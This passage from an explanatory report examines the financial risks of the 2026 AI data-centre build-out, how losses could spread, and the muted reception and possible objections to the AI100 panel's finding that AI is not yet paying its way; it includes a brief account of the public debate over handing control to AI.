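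Van Nieuwerburgh gives the most detailed account of the build-out's financial weaknesses, though he does not call it a bubble. He calculates that in 2026 the capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will for the first time exceed the cash from their operations. Outside investors therefore carry more of the risk. The risks he lists are dependence on a few tenants, obsolete equipment, construction delays and uncertain resale values.

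These risks compound one another. Suppose lenders supply 80% of the cost of a $41 billion campus, or $32.8 billion, and its only tenant stops paying after three years, before the owner has repaid any of the loan. The buildings and power supply are still worth about $13.7 billion, but the equipment has lost half of its original value of $27.3 billion, so the whole campus is now worth about $27.3 billion. The owner loses its entire stake of $8.2 billion, and the lenders lose $5.5 billion, or 17% of what they lent. They could avoid these losses if another tenant took over the lease, but there are few large AI developers to replace the first.

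Burry objects that hyperscalers assume too long a life for their chips. If he is right, the same example looks worse, because older equipment would sell for less. Riskier borrowers are also entering the market. 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg analysis, reports that technology companies' share of new junk bonds (bonds from borrowers with weak credit ratings) has nearly tripled since 2025, to a record 19.7%. Developers of AI infrastructure had sold more than $43 billion of these bonds by mid-October.

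Share prices on 4 December showed how much some of these companies depend on one customer, OpenAI. After reports that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, shares in the chip-rental company CoreWeave fell 12%, according to Forlini. Nvidia's fell 8%, though a hostile Senate hearing for its chief executive the day before also contributed to the drop.

### Demand, scarcity and better models

Optimists can answer that the customers are real and want more than the industry can supply. Anthropic paid a high price for computing power at short notice in the third quarter because it had more work than capacity, unlike the companies whose fibre sat idle in 2001. OpenAI's stall may also be brief. Forlini reports that its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. A person familiar with the company's finances told her that it holds $130 billion in cash, enough for nearly three years at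 the rate it expects to spend in 2026.

Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies since 2013, bases his confidence in AI on what it can do. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) argues that models now reach top scores within months on tests that should have challenged them for years, and that software agents do valuable work in programming and science. He attributes the gap between people who gain a lot from AI and those who gain little mainly to users' skill and how they set up the tools. As one sign that existing models can achieve more, he cites a coding study in which better tools and feedback raised a model's success rate from 52.5% to 65.5% without changing the model. Benaich profits if others share his confidence, but the improvement in the models is not in dispute.

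If Benaich is right, the weak returns found in company surveys should improve as people learn to use AI, and customers should be willing to pay more. It is less clear who would profit. Better technology helped to bankrupt the telecom companies, because each improvement in fibre cut the price of the capacity they had already built. AI is getting cheaper faster than bandwidth did, and Reuters reports that Anthropic warns its prices could be forced down by cheap models whose weights anyone can download. Rising capability is strong evidence that AI will be useful, but only moderate evidence that the owners of today's chips will recover what they spent on them.

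The pessimists' case is also incomplete, because heavy debt and few tenants would make a fall in demand very expensive but not more likely. On the evidence of late 2026, the data centres that depend on borrowed money and a single AI developer look the most like a bubble. The hyperscalers' own projects look safer, since those companies have other profitable businesses to absorb a loss and other uses for the chips.

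### What would settle the question

By the earlier estimate, customers would have to pay about 3.6 times Anthropic and OpenAI's current combined revenue to justify the equipment that four companies are buying in 2026. If other uses covered half the cost, customers would have to pay less than twice that revenue. Several measures should show whether the industry is on course to earn enough.

| Measure | Evidence for a bubble | Evidence against |
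|---|---|---|
| AI developers' combined revenue | Flat for several quarters while capacity grows | Triples within two or three years |
| Rents for older chips | Fall so far that owners switch off working machines | Stay high when a second customer takes over |
| New data centres | Stand empty, or tenants demand lower rents | Fill as soon as they open |
| Hyperscalers' free cash flow | Stays negative even after construction slows | Recovers while construction continues |

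The table excludes share prices because they can fall for reasons unrelated to AI's profits. Higher interest rates, for example, make profits expected far in the future worth less today.

A cut in construction would also be ambiguous. According to 凤凰网, investors sold shares after the American elections of November 2026 because newly elected Democrats might slow the building of data centres. A slowdown would hurt chipmakers and builders, but the owners of existing data centres might gain because their capacity would stay scarce.

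### How losses would spread

If spending fell sharply, chipmakers, builders and electricity suppliers would lose orders first. The direct damage to the American economy would be smaller than the cut in spending, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. If companies import 75% of what they put into data centres, as Furman assumes, a cut of $400 billion would reduce domestic production by about $100 billion, or 0.3% of GDP. Taiwan, South Korea and other exporters would bear much of the rest.

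Losses on shares could do more harm. By early November 2026, technology companies made up nearly half the value of the S&P 500, and pension funds that Bloomberg examined had about 44% of their share investments in the sector, according to 凤凰网. If American shareholders lost $10 trillion and cut their spending by 3 cents for every dollar lost, consumption would fall by $300 billion, or about 0.9% of GDP. That is three times the direct effect of the lost construction. Lower interest rates would reduce both effects.

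Debt determines how far the damage spreads beyond shareholders. The recession of 2001 was mild even though shareholders had lost trillions, partly because banks stayed sound. In 2008, mortgage losses reached banks that had borrowed heavily, and those banks sharply cut their lending. Bond funds, insurers, private lenders and banks all hold AI debt, and the opacity that worries the Bank of England makes it hard to know in advance which of them could not bear a loss.

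Investors who have borrowed can also spread losses to markets unrelated to AI. Suppose a hedge fund has $100 million of its own and borrows $400 million to buy $500 million of assets. If those assets fall 4%, the fund loses $20 million and has $80 million of its own money left. To keep the same ratio of debt to its own money, it can now hold only $400 million of assets, so it has to sell $80 million worth, four times what it lost. It will often sell whatever is easiest to sell, such as government bonds. If many funds do this at once, bond prices fall, and governments and households pay more to borrow.

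Something like this happened on a small scale in November 2026. The companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week, and Morningstar reports that hedge funds made the falls worse by reducing their borrowing. The Bank of England found little effect on other markets, but it warned that a more severe shock could force global investors to sell government debt.

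## How was the finding received?

The panel's finding that "AI is not yet paying its way" got little public response. Most accounts of the report left it out, and no direct reply from an economist, an investor or an AI company had surfaced by early December 2026.

The accounts from the first nine days came mainly from news sites, Stanford and panel members' employers. One was an interview with panel member Iyad Rahwan, *„KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden“*, which the German humanist news service hpd published on 18 November.

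| Account | Date | What came first | The economic finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantin, in The Next Web | 10 November | The limits of scaling | Quoted in the article and in its title for search engines |
| Smith, on AIhub | 10 November | The 12 takeaways | Absent |
| Stanford HAI's article | 10 November | Warfare, synthetic media and weak governance | Absent from the headline and summary |
| idw's German press release | 11 November | Science, industry and the public's say | Absent from the takeaway on investment |
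| Wooldridge's seminar | 18 November | Reasoning models and AI agents | Absent from the announced topics |
| The Financial Times | 18 November | Who should control AI | Absent from Stanford HAI's summary |
| hpd's interview with Rahwan | 18 November | The surprise of ChatGPT | Absent from the themes in the introduction |

### Two titles for one article

The Next Web, a technology news site, came closest to leading with the finding. The article's headline on the site is about scaling, but the title shown in search results and shared links is "Stanford AI100 report: AI 'is not yet paying its way'". That title includes neither of the panel's reasons for the finding.

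The line under the main headline changes the claim slightly, to AI investment "not yet paying off". An investment can fail to cover its costs this year and still pay off over its lifetime. In the article, Constantin gives the finding two sentences and then moves on to the backlash against data centres. She quotes no outside economist on whether the panel is right.

On AIhub, a site about AI research, Smith posted the 12 takeaways with a short introduction and no assessment. The finding is not among them because the panel left it out of its summary. People who read only the takeaways would learn that investment is unprecedented and that some fear a bubble, but not that the panel could see no return. The panel may have considered the finding less important than the others, or thought the takeaway on investment already covered the subject.

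### Stanford and the panel members

Stanford HAI published its own article by Shana Lynch, "The World Has Changed: Insights From The New AI100 Report", on the day of the release. In the summary, Lynch describes a technology that has "outrun both expectations and governance", with examples from the battlefield and synthetic media. Stanford HAI filed the article under topics including "Economy, Markets" and "Finance, Business", but neither the headline nor the summary contains an economic claim.

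Five days later, the institute announced new AI Index findings under the title "The Jagged Edge of the AI Boom". The announcement covers public opinion and uneven results in the labour market, topics closer to the finding. But it does not mention the panel, so it neither defends nor corrects the finding.

Michael Wooldridge, the panel's chair, also emphasised how widely people use AI. In a statement that Constantin quotes, he said that general-purpose AI had gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality". Before the report came out, Stanford HAI announced that his seminar at Stanford on 18 November would cover reasoning models, AI agents, the geopolitics of computing power and data, and the evidence on work. The announcement does not show what the audience asked him.

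The Max Planck Society, which runs Rahwan's institute, interviewed him and also published an English version of the interview, *AI has become a major force shaping our world*. When asked for the report's central message, Rahwan said that AI would significantly change human culture and institutions. He added that it was already fundamentally changing work and the value people place on human skills.

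That claim is about how people work, which can change a great deal without making their employers richer. The introduction to the interview also mentions Rahwan's view that Europe must use its "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that prompted the United States to spend heavily on science. He presumably thinks AI's eventual benefits, financial or not, justify a greater effort.

Other German coverage came largely from the employers of another panel member, Lucie Flek. The University of Bonn issued the idw release, and Winter wrote an English version for the Lamarr Institute. Both texts led with faster scientific discovery, disrupted industries and calls for more public input. They also advertised a public discussion of the report at the Deutsches Museum Bonn on 19 November. Because these texts are publicity for the report, their lack of criticism is not evidence that German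 economists accept the finding.

### The argument over "handoverism"

The Financial Times piece of 18 November, "The Dangers Of AI 'Handoverism'", connected the report to a different debate, about handoverism. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines this as the view that people ought to give an extremely powerful AI the final say over humanity's future. Parekh describes the handover as happening "gently, and by choice", unlike the violent takeovers of science fiction.

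The term spread quickly that month. Parekh recommends an essay by the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo as the best introduction, and reports that the venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought the term to a wider audience on 16 November. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of people working on AI safety support a handover.

According to Stanford HAI's summary, the Financial Times piece presented the AI100 authors' argument that society should treat the deployment of AI as a collective choice rather than as inevitable. This is close to the panel's ninth takeaway, that the public has had little say in AI. The summary does not mention returns, although the economic finding could have supported the argument, since poor returns would weaken the case for hurrying. But someone can oppose a handover to AI whether or not it is profitable.

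### Why so few replies?

A similar claim had attracted more attention two weeks earlier. Torsten Slok of Apollo wrote on 24 October that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" outside technology, and TechCrunch covered the claim the next day. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) linked to the TechCrunch article and drew at least 61 comments. On 26 October, Moore's *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms* (2026) also highlighted Slok's warning that mainstream American companies were pulling back on AI spending.

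Those articles and comments responded to Slok, not to the panel, but they show that people were interested in the subject. The two claims were probably received differently because Slok made poor returns the point of his article, whereas the panel put its verdict in a long report on many subjects and left it out of the summary.

The panel also added little for anyone who had followed the October debate. According to Slashdot, Slok had written that there were "still no signs of AI boosting productivity growth", so he had already made a version of both of the panel's claims. Commentators who disagreed could respond to him and dispute specific points in his charts.

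Anthropic's record flotation came nine days after the report and gave financial journalists a much larger story. Anthropic did not reply to the report, but this doesn't suggest that it agrees with the panel, because American securities rules discourage companies from making promotional statements around a share sale.

### Is the evidence too old?

Nobody has publicly criticised the finding, but one possible objection is that the panel can have seen little evidence about the effects of models released in the summer and autumn of 2026. Rahwan told hpd that the panel made most of its progress at a writing workshop in Oxford early that year, followed by many rounds of feedback. The panel did update some figures after the workshop, such as the amount of AI-related bond debt, which it gives as of mid-2026, but economic data take months to appear.

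The delay matters most for AI sellers' returns. Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October, 15 days before the report, probably too late for the panel to use them. The company's revenue per dollar of computing was about two and a half times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as at the end of 2025. If the panel wrote about AI sellers in the spring, it would have missed most of this improvement.

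Not all the newer evidence favours AI, however. OpenAI's losses grew during 2026, and in November Furman still saw only doubtful signs of a productivity gain. The objection is therefore fairly strong against the panel's claim about companies' returns, if the panel meant companies that sell AI, but weak against its claim about macroeconomic data.

The panel anticipated the objection by warning that its report would be out of date before anyone read it, and by writing "not yet". The warning is fair, but it applies to everything in the report, from military AI to deepfakes, so readers can't use it to tell which findings are out of date.

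The previous panel published its report 14 months before ChatGPT came out, and Rahwan said that it failed to foresee the excitement that followed. He attributes this to scaling, which surprised researchers by producing rapid progress without the new scientific ideas they had expected to need. That mistake was about what AI would be able to do, so it may not mean that the current panel is too cautious about returns. If scaling again goes further than the panel expects, AI will be more capable, but developers will also spend more on computing, so the returns could be better or worse.

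### Is it too early to judge?

One could also object that the finding would be true of almost any major technology at this stage. In July 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) noted that general-purpose technologies, which have uses across most of the economy, typically attract heavy investment before they produce measurable productivity gains. In Yicai's *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？* (2026), a Chinese business article from the same month, the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom says that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet had almost no effect on the macroeconomy in their first five years. Both comments came before the report, so neither is a reply to it.

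ChatGPT was not quite four years old when the panel published. If Bloom is right, economists should expect to see little effect on national figures by then, whether AI will eventually succeed or fail. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 50% chance of transforming the economy, that 95% of technologies that do so show no effect after four years, and that 99% of the others show none either. The chance that AI will succeed, given that no effect is visible, is

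(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 49%.

The panel's observation would lower this person's estimate by only one percentage point.

The finding should matter much more to people who expected quick results. Bloom says that many forecasters think generative AI will break the historical pattern and deliver large gains within five years. Suppose someone believed that a successful AI had a 60% chance of showing a visible effect by now. With 0.40 in place of 0.95, the calculation lowers the chance of success from 50% to 29%.

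The panel can answer this objection by saying that it described the present and made no forecast about returns. The objection is stronger against people who cite the finding as proof that AI will fail. Bloom's comparison also concerns whole economies, so it has little bearing on investors, who can lose money on a technology that later succeeds.

### Did the panel have the right expertise?

None of the eight panelists identified in coverage of the report and its essay competition is an economist. In his interview with hpd, Rahwan said that computer scientists built the technology but do not necessarily have the concepts and scientific tools to study its social effects fully, including its effects on work. He was explaining why he had brought together researchers from economics, psychology, biology and other fields in 2019 to argue for a wider study of AI systems. His point could support an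 objection to the panel's finding based on the panelists' backgrounds, though he was not criticising the finding himself.

Rahwan said that the people who gave the panel feedback on drafts included members of the standing committee, which has economic expertise. This makes an elementary economic mistake less likely, although he did not say who reviewed which passage. The panel's reading of the macroeconomic data also broadly agrees with that of Furman and the Federal Reserve economists, so that part of the finding doesn't depend on the panel's credentials.

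AI researchers also have some reason to make their field look successful, so they may be more credible than a known sceptic when they say that AI is not covering its costs. But few university researchers can afford to train the largest models, and their own work on cleverer methods looks more valuable if scaling is expensive and reaching its limits. It is hard to say which interest is stronger. The expertise objection is a good reason to check the finding against economic research, but not to reject it.

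### One sentence for several questions

The finding's brevity is a more serious problem, because people can disagree about it without contradicting each other. A critic who cited Stanford HAI's estimate of consumer surplus and a defender who cited OpenAI's losses would both be right.

The Information reports that attempts to measure the return on AI, even within a single company, are often "uncertain, confusing or incomplete". A judgment about the whole economy depends on many such measurements, and on others that nobody has made.

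The panel partly answers this objection by giving two reasons that limit the claim to macroeconomic data and companies' returns. A narrower sentence, such as "AI's gains are not yet visible in national statistics or company returns", would have been easier to defend. It would also have made clear to people who saw only the quotation that the panel had not tried to weigh every benefit of AI against every drawback.
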